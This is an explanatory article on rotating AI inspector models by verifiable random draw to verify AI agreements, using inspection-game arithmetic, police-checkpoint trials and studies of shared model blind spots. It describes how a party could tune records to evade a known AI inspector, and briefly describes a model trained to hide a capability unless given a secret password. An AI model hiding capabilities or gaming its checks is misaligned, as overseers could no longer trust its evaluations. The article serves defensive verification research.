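# Choosing AI inspectors by verifiable random draw

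## What problem would rotating AI inspectors solve?

Rotating AI inspectors are a proposed way of checking whether a state, company or other body keeps rules it has agreed to. An AI model reads the records of the body under inspection and reports whether they show a breach. The parties to the agreement list several models, pick one at random for each inspection, and afterwards check that the pick was honest. The idea belongs to a wider field, the verification of agreements about AI, which is motivated by the worry that governments will not limit their own AI development without evidence that rivals are doing the same. As Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, so an agreement may depend on each side's ability to check the other.

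Training code, experiment logs and customer data would show a foreign inspector whether a party had kept the rules, but they would also reveal a great deal of other sensitive information. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance* and regard it as the central political obstacle to some agreements. A human inspector remembers what he has seen, but engineers can design software to retain and transmit only what the job requires, as Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification*, an article for the online magazine Lawfare.

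An AI model, called the *inspector model*, can therefore do the reading in the human's place. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one arrangement for rival states. The inspected party keeps its records and gives the other side only cryptographic fingerprints of them. When the other side challenges some of those records, their full text goes into a sealed computing environment on the inspected party's site. AI agents can screen the text there, and the environment releases only a disclosure in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

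*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives an example of what such a disclosure might contain. Under a ban on certain kinds of AI research, an AI would screen the code, logs and research documents of the organisations most likely to break the ban. It might report in a single line that a piece of code implements a novel training algorithm and therefore counts as restricted research. The human inspectors would not learn the proprietary details. Scher sees two difficulties. Outsiders have to verify that the right review happens every time it should, and the reviewing AI has to be competent, resistant to jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into dropping its instructions) and not trying to sabotage the check.

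An inspector can also fail because it lacks evidence. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), a blueprint for automated checks under laws such as the EU AI Act, warns that an inspector will pass a system that breaks the rules if nobody supplies the facts that would prove it. Changing the inspector does not supply those facts. Rotation addresses a different failure, in which the inspector has all the evidence but misjudges it because the inspected party has arranged things to cause that mistake.

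### Tuning to a known inspector

A party that knows which model will read its records, and can get hold of that model, can test draft records on it as often as it likes and revise them until they pass. This is called *tuning*, which means shaping conduct to satisfy a particular inspector without following the rule the inspector enforces. The party is looking for a *blind spot*, a kind of violation that the model misses.

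*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a mild case of the problem in recruitment. The researchers took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI became common, had several language models write their own versions, and then had the models judge between them. Most of the models favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose résumés came from the same model that did the screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

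An applicant who knows which model an employer uses for screening can therefore gain an edge just by using the same one, without searching for a weakness or becoming any better at the job. The pipelines were simulations and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems. But a state hiding a forbidden training run would have far more at stake than a job applicant, and far more computing power to search for weaknesses.

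Harack and colleagues describe how a determined party could train a model to perform modestly unless the user supplies a secret password. Outside testers would see an unremarkable system and pass it, while the owner kept the forbidden capability for itself.

Harack writes that a party who knows the detailed content of the tests can "teach to the test" and "produce computations that pass the tests while defying their ...". He does not discuss which AI model carries out the inspection, but his point extends easily to that choice. When a model does the judging, it is a large part of the test, and anyone with a copy can find out in advance how it would rule on almost any record.

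### The secret inspector and its price

One solution is to keep the inspector model's identity secret. Harack and colleagues recommend something similar for tests. They suggest building the verification system in the open, so that everyone can look for faults, but keeping at least some of the test content private. If the inspected party doesn't know which model reads its records, it cannot rehearse against that model, though it could start if someone leaked the model's name.

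The Dutch government used a secret inspector called SyRI, which compared files from different public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their conduct. It said the system was a simple decision tree, but the Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not check this because the government had given it no verifiable information. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a risk report about them. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing aim but held the legislation unlawful because its safeguards were too weak to justify the intrusion on private life. Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out that, in practice, people under suspicion could hardly challenge a decision to investigate them.

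A government that fails a secret arms-control inspection faces the same predicament, although the human right to private life on which the ruling rests would not help it, and SyRI was by the State's account nothing like a modern language model. The government cannot tell whether the inspector was competent, whether its rival faced the same inspector or a more lenient one, or whether somebody picked this inspector because it was likely to return a bad result. A guilty party will make the same complaints, and no outsider will be able to show that they are baseless.

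The dilemma is harder between states, because a secret test can also be used for spying. In an example from Harack and colleagues, the inspecting side slips in a test of whether a military's AI model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns of a weakness in that military. The inspected side will want to read the test before it runs, but the inspecting side will refuse, since the inspected side could then tune its model to pass. Harack and colleagues expect "a kind of dance" between the two over how to demonstrate compliance, and say it is unclear where it would end.

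One of their suggestions is to vet secret tests with further tests, which are revealed only after the secret test's author has locked it in, so the author cannot prepare for them. But each further test works only once, because everyone can prepare for it after its first use.

### A pool, a draw and a check

Random rotation keeps the surprise but removes most of the secrecy. The parties first fix a *pool*, the set of models from which every inspector will come. For each inspection, they make a *draw*, a random choice of one model that neither side can predict or influence. Afterwards, each side checks that the draw followed the agreed procedure and that the chosen model carried out the inspection.

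In a hypothetical example, two rival states, X and Y, have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. After long negotiation, they settle on five inspector models, A to E, which both sides have tested. They record a fingerprint of each exact version so that nobody can swap in another later. They also fix the instructions the inspector will receive and the findings it may return.

When X is due for inspection, it first locks its records for the period by handing over fingerprints that would expose any later edit. The two sides draw a model only after that, because if X knew the result first, it could rewrite its records to suit the chosen model. To make the draw, X and Y can combine secret numbers that each committed to in advance, or use a public service that issues random values on a schedule. Suppose they draw model C. It runs in the sealed environment, reads the records that Y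 has challenged, and returns one of the permitted findings, such as "no breach found" or the number of the rule that X has broken. Both sides then recompute the draw and check that the agreed version of C was the model that ran. When Y is due for inspection, they draw again from all five models, so C may be chosen again.

X now has an answer to most of its doubts. It tested C before C entered the pool, so it has some idea of C's competence. Nobody picked C to hurt X. Y draws from the same pool at the same odds, although it may happen to get a more lenient model. A fair draw will not reassure X much if the five models judge very differently.

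If X has tuned its records to get past A, and all five inspectors are equally likely to be drawn, X will face A in an average of one inspection out of five. In the other four, the tuning helps only to the extent that B, C, D or E shares A's blind spot. Whether these odds are enough to deter X depends on what it stands to gain and lose. X knows which inspectors are in the pool, so it can try to tune its records to all five. The scheme assumes that this is much harder than tuning to one.

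The hiring experiment gives some reason for caution. DeepSeek-V3 clearly preferred its own résumés to Llama 3.3's, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not consistently prefer their own to another model's. An applicant who wrote a résumé for one of these two models but was screened by the other might have lost very little.

An alternative to rotation is to run all five models every time and let them vote, which can help. Xu and colleagues tried a majority vote as one of two remedies for the bias, and the remedies reduced it by between 17% and 63% across the models they tested. But running all five takes more computation, and because the panel never changes, X can rehearse against the five together until three of them pass its records.

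### Which records, when, and by which model

An inspection can be random in which records are read, when it happens, or which model reads them, and each kind of randomness stops a different kind of cheating.

A data centre answers far too many requests for anyone to check them all, so Harack and colleagues suggest checking a random subset. The inspecting side would select it after the inspected party has committed to the full set, so the party could not confine its violations to records that nobody will read. If one record in a hundred shows a violation, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But the inspector must also recognise the violation. If A is the inspector and X has tuned every bad record to get past A, A will find no violations however large the sample is.

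Unpredictable timing keeps a party from cleaning up before an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and that state may not refuse. The challenging member chooses the time instead of a lottery, but the surprise serves the same purpose. According to Scher, no member has yet used this right. Surprise doesn't prevent tuning either, because records that X tuned when it first wrote them need no last-minute cleaning.

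Drawing the model at random is meant to counter tuning and little else. Harack and colleagues' report raises the closely related idea of randomly exchanging parts of a secret test for openly developed equivalents, to see whether the test's behavior changes sharply. That would catch a dishonest tester, whereas rotation is meant to catch a dishonest inspected party. An agreement could use all three kinds of randomness, and X and Y would probably want to. None of them covers a data centre that X never declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, to be done partly through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

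### What exists today

Several of the components are already in ordinary use. Software companies review their code with AI tools, such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot, which Scher cites. These tools look mainly for bugs and security holes, so someone would have to adapt them to look for treaty violations. Confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program on data that the machine's operator cannot read, is a commercial product and comes with recent Nvidia AI chips. Harack describes a demonstration that went further, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks this approach could work at scale now for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China, because its designers did not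 intend it to withstand such capable attackers.

An AI inspector that two rival states both accept is still only a proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a mutually trusted AI system that conducts evaluations as potentially very useful, but only if AI technology develops favourably. Baker and colleagues add that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices that verification between states would need. Choosing the inspector by random draw is even further from practice. Other fields already use fair draws and public sources of random numbers, but no state, regulator or company is publicly known to pick its AI inspector this way from an agreed pool and let the inspected party verify the choice.

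## When does an unpredictable inspector deter better than a known one?

Whether state X hides a forbidden training run depends on what it would gain, what it would lose if caught, and how likely it is to be caught. Mathematicians study such decisions as *inspection games*, the simplest of which needs only three numbers. In these games, according to von Stengel (2014), an inspector with limited resources checks that another party keeps legal obligations it has an incentive to break. Researchers have applied inspection games to arms control, tax audits, fare dodging and pollution.

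Call the gain from an undetected violation g, the loss from a detected one F, and the chance of detection p. F covers everything that follows a catch, such as sanctions or the end of the agreement, and X keeps none of the gain. On average, then, a violation brings X (1 − p)g − pF. This average falls below zero, and the threat of inspection deters X, when

p > g / (g + F).

If g is 1 and F is 4, the threshold is 0.2, and X's average result is 1 − 5p. Raising the penalty F to 9 would lower the threshold to 0.1. Raising the prize g to 16 while keeping F at 4 would raise it to 0.8. The formula holds only if X knows p and cares only about average results. A cautious government would be deterred at a lower p, and a government that thought its survival depended on the training run might not be deterred at any p.

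Suppose model A carries out every inspection and X knows it. If X finds conduct that A can't detect, p is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter X.

Now suppose the two sides draw one of the five models at equal odds. Assume that each model misses everything in its blind spot and catches 90% of everything else. Conduct that passes only A meets another model in four inspections out of five, so p is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The more models X's conduct passes, the better its prospects:

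| Models that the conduct passes | Chance of a catch in one inspection | X's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.72 | −2.6 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.54 | −1.7 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.36 | −0.8 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.18 | +0.1 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | +1 |

The draw deters X until its conduct can pass four models. At that point X can expect a small gain from cheating, but raising the penalty from 4 to 4.6 would turn that gain into a loss. How many models real conduct can pass at once depends on how much the models' blind spots overlap.

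The draw can also weaken deterrence. If X cannot tune to any model, a known inspector deters it as well as a random one, and a known good inspector deters it better. Suppose A catches 90% of violations and the other four catch 50% each. Always using A gives p = 0.9, while the draw gives 0.58. The draw is worth using only when knowing the inspector would let X lower p by more than the weaker inspectors in the pool lower it.

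### One secret model or a fresh draw each time

The parties could also draw one model by a procedure that hides the result from X, and use that model for every inspection. For a single inspection, this works as well as rotation, because conduct that passes four models out of five has a 0.18 chance of being caught either way.

The two schemes give X different odds of escape when inspections repeat. Suppose X's violation leaves traces that will be present in ten successive inspections, and only model C can detect them. Under the fixed secret model, there is an 80% chance that the single draw picked one of the other four models, in which case X escapes all ten times. If the draw picked C, X will almost certainly be caught. Under rotation, X has to survive ten separate draws, with an 82% chance each time, so its chance of escaping all ten is about 14% (0.82^10).

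| Models that the conduct passes | Escapes ten inspections, fixed secret model | Escapes ten inspections, rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | under 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 0.04% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 1.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 14% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |

Rotation and a secret model produce the same number of catches on average. If inspections continued regardless of what they found, either scheme would flag the violation in row four an average of 1.8 times in ten inspections. The secret model would flag it about nine times in one case out of five and never in the rest. Rotation spreads the flags over more cases, which is better because nine flags for the same violation are worth little more than one.

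X can also learn about a secret model from its inspection results, even if nobody steals the model's name. Before its first inspection, X thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is blind to its conduct. After one clean result, it can be almost 98% sure, and its chance of being caught at the next inspection drops from 18% to about 2%. X could therefore begin with a small breach that it can explain away, and start a large one only if the result is clean. Under rotation, X learns nothing about the next draw from a clean result.

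All these figures assume that each draw is independent of earlier draws and of anything X does, that X keeps the same conduct throughout, without retuning between inspections, and that a model's misses outside its blind spot are independent from one inspection to the next. The last assumption is doubtful because software may well make the same mistake whenever it reads the same record. If C always misses the same 10% of violations outside its blind spot, X's chance of escape rises from 14% to about 20% under rotation, and from 80% to 82% under the fixed model.

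Deterrence also depends on when X collects its gain. If X gains from the training run only after passing all ten inspections, it faces an 86% chance of losing 4 against a 14% chance of winning 1, and rotation deters it easily. If X instead gains 1 each time it passes and stops after the first catch, each inspection under rotation is the same slightly favourable bet, worth 0.1 on average. X still expects to gain by repeating that bet, about 0.5 in total, compared with about 7.2 under the fixed secret model. Rotation removes most of the expected gain from this kind of cheating, but removing the rest requires a heavier penalty or a better pool.

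### The best odds for the draw

With five equally good models, equal odds are best. If the parties drew A 40% of the time and each of the others 15%, X would tune to A and face a detection chance of 0.54, instead of 0.72 under equal odds. Any other uneven split would also give X a model to tune to that is drawn more than 20% of the time.

When the models differ in quality, the best odds are less obvious. Take a pool of two, A and B, in which A is the better inspector. Each number below is the chance of a catch, which Y wants as high as possible and X as low as possible:

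| | X tunes to A | X tunes to B | X passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A inspects | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B inspects | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

We leave out the last column for now. If Y draws A and B with equal odds, conduct tuned to A has a 0.30 chance of being caught and conduct tuned to B has a 0.45 chance, so X tunes to A. Y does better by drawing B more often. If Y draws A 40% of the time and B 60%, both kinds of conduct have a 0.36 chance of being caught, and X gains nothing by choosing between them. Any other odds would make one kind less likely to be caught, and X would choose that kind.

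Game theorists call this the *minimax* strategy because it limits the harm that the best-informed opponent can do. Here it means drawing B, the weaker inspector, more often, because only B can catch conduct tuned to A. X can also randomize, and if it tunes to A 60% of the time and to B 40%, its chance of being caught is 0.36 whichever model is drawn. Neither side can improve on 0.36 unless the other makes a mistake.

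The last column is the exception. If X has conduct that passes both models, the chance of catching it is zero, whatever the odds of drawing each model. The same is true of a larger pool if every model in it misses the conduct. The parties would have to change the pool, and a small change may not be enough. Suppose they have five models that all miss the conduct, and they add a sixth that catches it 90% of the time. If they draw the sixth model one time in six, p = 0.15, which is still below the threshold of 0.2. They would have to draw it more than two times in nine to exceed the threshold.

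The minimax strategy works even if X knows the percentages, as long as X cannot predict the draw itself. Publishing the percentages can even help. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), discusses *inspector leadership*, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016 version) shows that the inspected party sometimes cheats without this commitment, but complies as long as inspections remain if the inspector commits to the same random schedule.

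The commitment has to be believable, though. If Y could quietly rerun the draw after an unwelcome result, or skip an inspection to save money, X would have no reason to believe the announced odds. A draw that both sides can check afterwards makes Y's announcement credible, so X's right to check also helps Y deter X. The condition "as long as inspections remain" also matters in practice, because under a treaty that allows Y a fixed number of inspections a year, X knows when the last one is over.

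### Why not run all five models every time?

If any single flag counts, a panel of all five models catches far more than one model drawn at random, because it misses only conduct that passes all five. If conduct passes four models, the fifth still catches it 90% of the time.

Using all five models at each inspection also accuses more innocent parties. Suppose each model wrongly flags 3% of clean records, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Over ten inspections, an honest X would have a 78% chance of at least one false accusation, compared with 26% under rotation. These figures are only illustrative, because real models will have unequal false-alarm rates and their mistakes may coincide.

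Requiring a majority of three flags almost abolishes false alarms, but X then needs to get past only three models:

| | One model drawn at random | All five, any flag counts | All five, three flags needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches conduct that passes 1 model | 72% | 99.99% | 95% |
| Catches conduct that passes 2 models | 54% | 99.9% | 73% |
| Catches conduct that passes 3 models | 36% | 99% | 0% |
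| Catches conduct that passes 4 models | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| Flags a clean record | 3% | 14% | 0.03% |

A majority panel works very well against an X that can pass one or two models, but is useless against an X that can pass three. Rotation weakens more gradually as X becomes able to pass more models.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an honest party can be penalised too. If a false flag brings the same penalty as a true one, and f is the chance of a false flag, the chance of detection has to exceed (g + fF)/(g + F). This raises the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.22 with one randomly drawn model, and to about 0.31 with the any-flag panel. A panel that catches 90% of violations is still well above that threshold, so false alarms mainly harm the honest party and the agreement, which has to survive the accusations. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential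 Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party still complies when inspectors announce their procedure in advance and may raise false alarms.

A panel takes about five times as much computation as rotation, and it exposes every model at every inspection. X learns from each result how all five models together judged its records, whereas under rotation it learns about only one. The added exposure matters only if X doesn't already have copies of all five that it can run itself.

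For most treaties, the choice would depend on what happens after a flag. Y can tolerate the any-flag panel's 14% if a flag only leads to a second reading by people both sides trust, but not if it leads straight to a public accusation. The parties could also run one random model routinely and use the full panel for the records they care about most.

### When a wrong guess costs nothing

An estimate from computer security puts the value of fresh draws much lower. Many operating systems place parts of a program at random addresses in memory, so an attacker who wants to hijack the program has to guess where they are. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked a web server with this protection and broke in after 216 seconds on average. They then calculated how much choosing new addresses after every guess would help.

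The attacker had to find one of 65,536 equally likely positions. If the position stays fixed, he can rule out each failed guess and needs about 32,768 guesses on average. If it changes after every guess, he can't rule anything out and needs 65,536 on average. For N positions, the averages are (N + 1)/2 and N, so re-randomizing can't more than double the expected number of guesses. With a pool of five models, an attacker who has to guess the right one needs three guesses on average if it stays fixed and five if it is redrawn after every guess.

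Different stakes explain the apparent conflict between a factor of two and the drop from 80% to 14%. An attacker who guesses a memory address wrong crashes one process, which the server restarts, and needs only one right guess to succeed. X, however, has to guess right at every inspection and loses F if it guesses wrong once.

Rotation can backfire where the stakes resemble those of the web server. Suppose that X needs an inspector's approval for an application, that a refusal carries no penalty, and that X may resubmit as often as it likes. X has tuned its application to get past model A. If the inspector is a fixed secret model, X has a 20% chance of ever getting through, ignoring chance misses. If the parties draw a new model for each of ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that A will come up at least once, which is all X needs. Parties who want to rotate inspectors for licences or export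 approvals should therefore penalise refusals or send each resubmission back to the model that refused it.

Shacham and colleagues concluded that designers should enlarge the set of possible positions before trying to change positions more often. They also found that frequent changes limit the damage when the layout leaks some other way. Both points apply to inspectors. Adding models with different blind spots will probably help the parties more than drawing more often from a small pool, and a leaked name is much less useful to X if it applies to only one inspection.

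### A threat spread too thin

Random enforcement can also fail because the threat to each person is too weak to change what they do. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares school exams to the policing of speeding drivers. He argues that the best rules depend on how hard it is to learn and to monitor, and that incentives have to be concentrated on people who find the desired action hard. For pupils who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test will cover, because they may study nothing if it could cover anything.

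If a few police patrols spread out over a long road, the chance of a fine at any point may be so low that everybody speeds everywhere. If the police instead announce that they will watch one dangerous stretch, drivers at least slow down there.

The same thing can happen in a pool of specialists. Suppose each of the five models catches 90% of one kind of violation and none of the other four kinds. At equal odds, each kind is caught with probability p = 0.18, just below the threshold, so the draw deters X from none of them. Announcing that A will carry out every inspection would deter only the kind that A catches. The parties could do better by dropping E and drawing from the remaining four at equal odds. The four kinds those models catch would then each be caught with probability 0.225, which is enough to deter them, but X would be free to commit the fifth.

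That works only while X cannot get what it wants from the fifth kind, and it also depends on how tempted X is. If the penalty were 5 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 0.167 and the full pool would deter all five kinds, so there would be no reason to give one up. A random threat therefore works better against a party that is fairly easy to deter, and an announced, concentrated one works better against a party with a strong motive to cheat, provided the parties can cover the violations that matter most. Enforcers can also combine the two. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional, randomly timed bursts of intense surveillance.

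### Rotating police checkpoints in Rajasthan

Police checkpoints for drunk drivers provide good field evidence on rotation. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial at 223 police stations in Rajasthan, India, in 2010 and 2011. Each station chief first named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held evening checkpoints only at the best of the three, others moved between all three on random days, and a control group held no regular checkpoints. The researchers also randomly assigned the number of checkpoints, from one to three a week, for periods of one to three months.

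Drivers had little prior experience of such checks. Surveyors saw the police run a checkpoint seven times in 925 nights of observation at control stations.

Across all the stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%, counting the crackdown and the three months after it. Rotation accounted for most of this. Rotating stations had 35% fewer night-time accidents and 36% fewer night-time deaths, while the estimates for fixed stations were much smaller. The difference between rotating and fixed stations was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. (The paper's abstract attributes the 17% and 25% to rotating checkpoints alone. Its main text gives them as averages over both kinds.)

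The arrest figures suggest that this is because drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. At fixed checkpoints, more frequent checks meant fewer drunk drivers caught per night, but at rotating stations this effect disappeared. After the campaign, the police held one last checkpoint in each area at the second-best location, which the fixed stations had never used. Rotating stations caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than control stations did, and fixed stations caught 32% fewer, although the effect for fixed stations lasted only 39 days. Banerjee and colleagues had thought that fixed checkpoints might push drunk drivers onto this second road, but apparently some drivers who met the police on one road concluded that the other was risky too. Only 109 stations carried out this last check, so these two figures are less certain than the accident data.

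This evidence is encouraging for AI inspectors, but indirect. The police rotated the checkpoint's location, not the examiner, so a drunk driver could avoid the checkpoint but couldn't prepare to pass the breathalyser. Rotation also covered three roads instead of one, and the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from surprise and how much from wider coverage. Visiting the three roads on a predictable schedule might have achieved part of the effect.

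The best policy also depended heavily on what drivers knew. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of driver learning to the data and used it to simulate other policies. Given drivers' actual initial beliefs, the best campaign lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were checking every road. If they had known the police's plan from the beginning, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on drivers' favourite road. State X is more like these well-informed drivers because it knows the pool and the odds before the first inspection. The trial therefore supports rotation against offenders who are still learning, but the simulation gives some support to Lazear's case for concentrating enforcement once they know the plan.

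### Random review of AI answers

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to the training of AI systems in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 idea that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. In their version, one AI model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send an answer for closer examination. They use "incentive" to mean anything in the training that makes a behaviour more likely, and don't claim that either model consciously weighs its options.

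Under their deterrence condition, training discourages bad answers when the chance of an audit exceeds the solver's temptation divided by the gap between its reward for an acceptable answer and its punishment for a bad one. With a temptation of 1 and a gap of 5, the threshold is again 0.2. The required chance rises if the examiner makes mistakes. An examiner that condemns 90% of bad answers and 3% of good ones has only 87% of the deterrent effect of a perfect one.

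The simple inspection game leaves out the auditor's own incentives. Auditing takes effort and sometimes leads to false accusations, so it is worthwhile only if there are enough bad answers to find. Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for each catch, but loses 1 for each audit and 2 for each false accusation. Auditing is then no longer worthwhile once more than 75% of the answers are good. But when the auditor checks less, the solver has reason to misbehave again. Agarwal and colleagues show that under ordinary conditions neither side can settle on one fixed behaviour. An equilibrium exists in which both act at random, but it is generally unstable. A state that has paid for years of inspections and found nothing will also be tempted to cut back, which is another argument for writing the inspection schedule and odds into the treaty.

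Their main remedy is to keep adjusting the rewards during training. In an experiment with a small coding model, this cut the share of wrong solutions among all responses from 62% to 29%, while fixed rewards left it at about 60%. Each method had only one training run. On a second set of coding problems, the model trained with adjusted rewards again gave fewer wrong solutions, partly because it declined to answer far more often. It also solved fewer problems overall than a model trained with a simple fixed reward.

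Agarwal and colleagues also propose a protocol closer to the random draw, which this experiment did not test. The auditor flags suspicious answers, and every flagged answer goes to a judge, such as a human or another evaluator outside the two models' control. Each unflagged answer also goes to the judge with a fixed probability, ρ. The protocol makes this random choice only after the answer and the flag are final, and hides it from both models. Every answer therefore has at least a ρ chance of being judged, even if the auditor flags nothing. When the judge finds a violation that the auditor passed, both models can receive a penalty, so an auditor gains nothing by staying silent. A very small ρ saves money but gives noisy estimates of how many violations the auditor passes.

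X and Y could add such a review to their draw. Suppose a trusted team of human inspectors, who also catch 90% of violations, re-examines one in ten of the records that the chosen model has passed. Conduct that gets past four of the five models would then have about a 0.25 chance of being detected instead of 0.18, which is enough to deter X. Conduct that gets past all five would have a 0.09 chance, whatever the odds of the draw. To raise that above 0.2, the team would have to re-examine more than 22% of the cleared records, and X would have to let people read material it had hoped to show only to software.

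## How much do AI models share the same blind spots?

The random draw stops deterring state X once its conduct can pass four of the five models, so the value of rotation depends on how little the models' blind spots overlap. Some researchers have measured this overlap by attacking one model and then trying the same attack on other models. Others have given many models the same test and compared their mistakes. Both groups studied image recognition, exam questions and text labelling, not treaty inspections, so their figures are only a rough guide to what X and Y could expect.

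### Pools of image classifiers

*Moving-target defence* is the security practice of repeatedly changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. The randomized memory addresses that Shacham and colleagues attacked are an example. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks that label pictures. An attacker can make a network mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Software at a bank might then read a 1 on a cheque as a 9. MTDeep keeps several networks for the same task and picks one at random for each picture. The attacker knows all the networks and can build an attack for any of them, but doesn't know which one will read the picture. Similarly, State X knows all the candidate inspectors and can build an attack for any of them, but doesn't know which one will be drawn.

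The defence works only if an attack on one network tends to fail on the others. Sengupta and colleagues call this property *differential immunity*. To measure it, they take each attack in turn and find the highest and lowest percentage of pictures on which it fools any network in the pool. The attack's score is

(highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1),

and the pool's differential immunity is the lowest score among all the attacks. A pool scores 1 if every attack has at least one network that it never fools. It scores close to 0 if some attack fools every network nearly all the time.

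In a test with handwritten digits, the pool held three networks of quite different designs. An attack built for one of them fooled it on 88.4% of pictures, but it also fooled the other two on about 64%. That gives (88.4 − 63.6 + 1) / (88.4 + 1), or 0.29, which was the lowest score and therefore the pool's. A second pool, of six networks that label photographs, did little better. (Sengupta and colleagues give its score as 0.34, although the fooling rates they print work out at about 0.40.)

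Drawing from the six networks still helped. When every picture was an attack, the best odds for the draw gave 42% accuracy, compared with about 20% for most of the networks used alone. The attacker still succeeded 58% of the time because some attacks also worked on networks they weren't built for. If each attack had worked only on its own target, an equal draw would have limited the attacker to about one success in six, ignoring ordinary mistakes. The best odds also left out two of the six networks, by much the same reasoning as the minimax strategy. In a further test on three networks that the researchers had already hardened against attacks, drawing at equal odds was worse than always using the best one.

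Differential immunity alone would be a poor guide for X and Y, because it depends only on the network that resists an attack best. Conduct that passes A, B, C and D but never E would score a perfect 1, even though the draw would pick E only one time in five.

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) replaces its whole pool of models after a set number of queries, 1,000 in the experiments. To build a pool, it makes ten variants of one base network by slightly altering the weights, retrains each on differently transformed pictures, and hardens some against known attacks. A detector first checks whether a picture looks suspicious, and the most confident model of the appropriate type then labels it, so the choice within the pool isn't random.

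Amich and colleagues tested the effect of replacing a pool by taking altered pictures that had fooled the first pool and showing them to four later ones. About 87% of the altered handwritten digits failed to fool the later pools, but only about 21% of the altered small colour photographs failed, so an attacker could have reused nearly four out of five of those photographs. A new pool can therefore share the old pool's blind spots, at least when every pool descends from the same base network.

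In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) found that attackers could still evade several moving target defences.

### Language models make the same mistakes

An inspector that reads code, logs and documents would be a language model, and language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. It compares each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most right answers anyway. On the 71-model leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had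 picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the 349-model leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Pairs of models agreed more if they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. Even after the researchers allowed for these factors, more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. X and Y could easily put two such models in their pool and believe they were independent inspectors.

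*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a similarity score that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. That level of agreement scores 0, and agreement on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, scores 0.5. For questions with more than two options, two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the score also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

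The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. X and Y want competent inspectors, but the most competent ones may share the most blind spots.

Neither study shows whether models fail together because they are alike or because the questions are hard. Many unrelated models will fail a difficult question, and some wrong answers are so plausible that nearly every model picks them. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to separate these causes. They tested 18 models from six families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model they estimated the chance of failing a question of a given difficulty, then looked for pairs that failed together more often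 than those chances implied. They gave extra weight to easy questions, where a shared failure is more surprising. A separate measure counted how often a pair chose the same wrong answer, after allowing for how many other models had chosen it.

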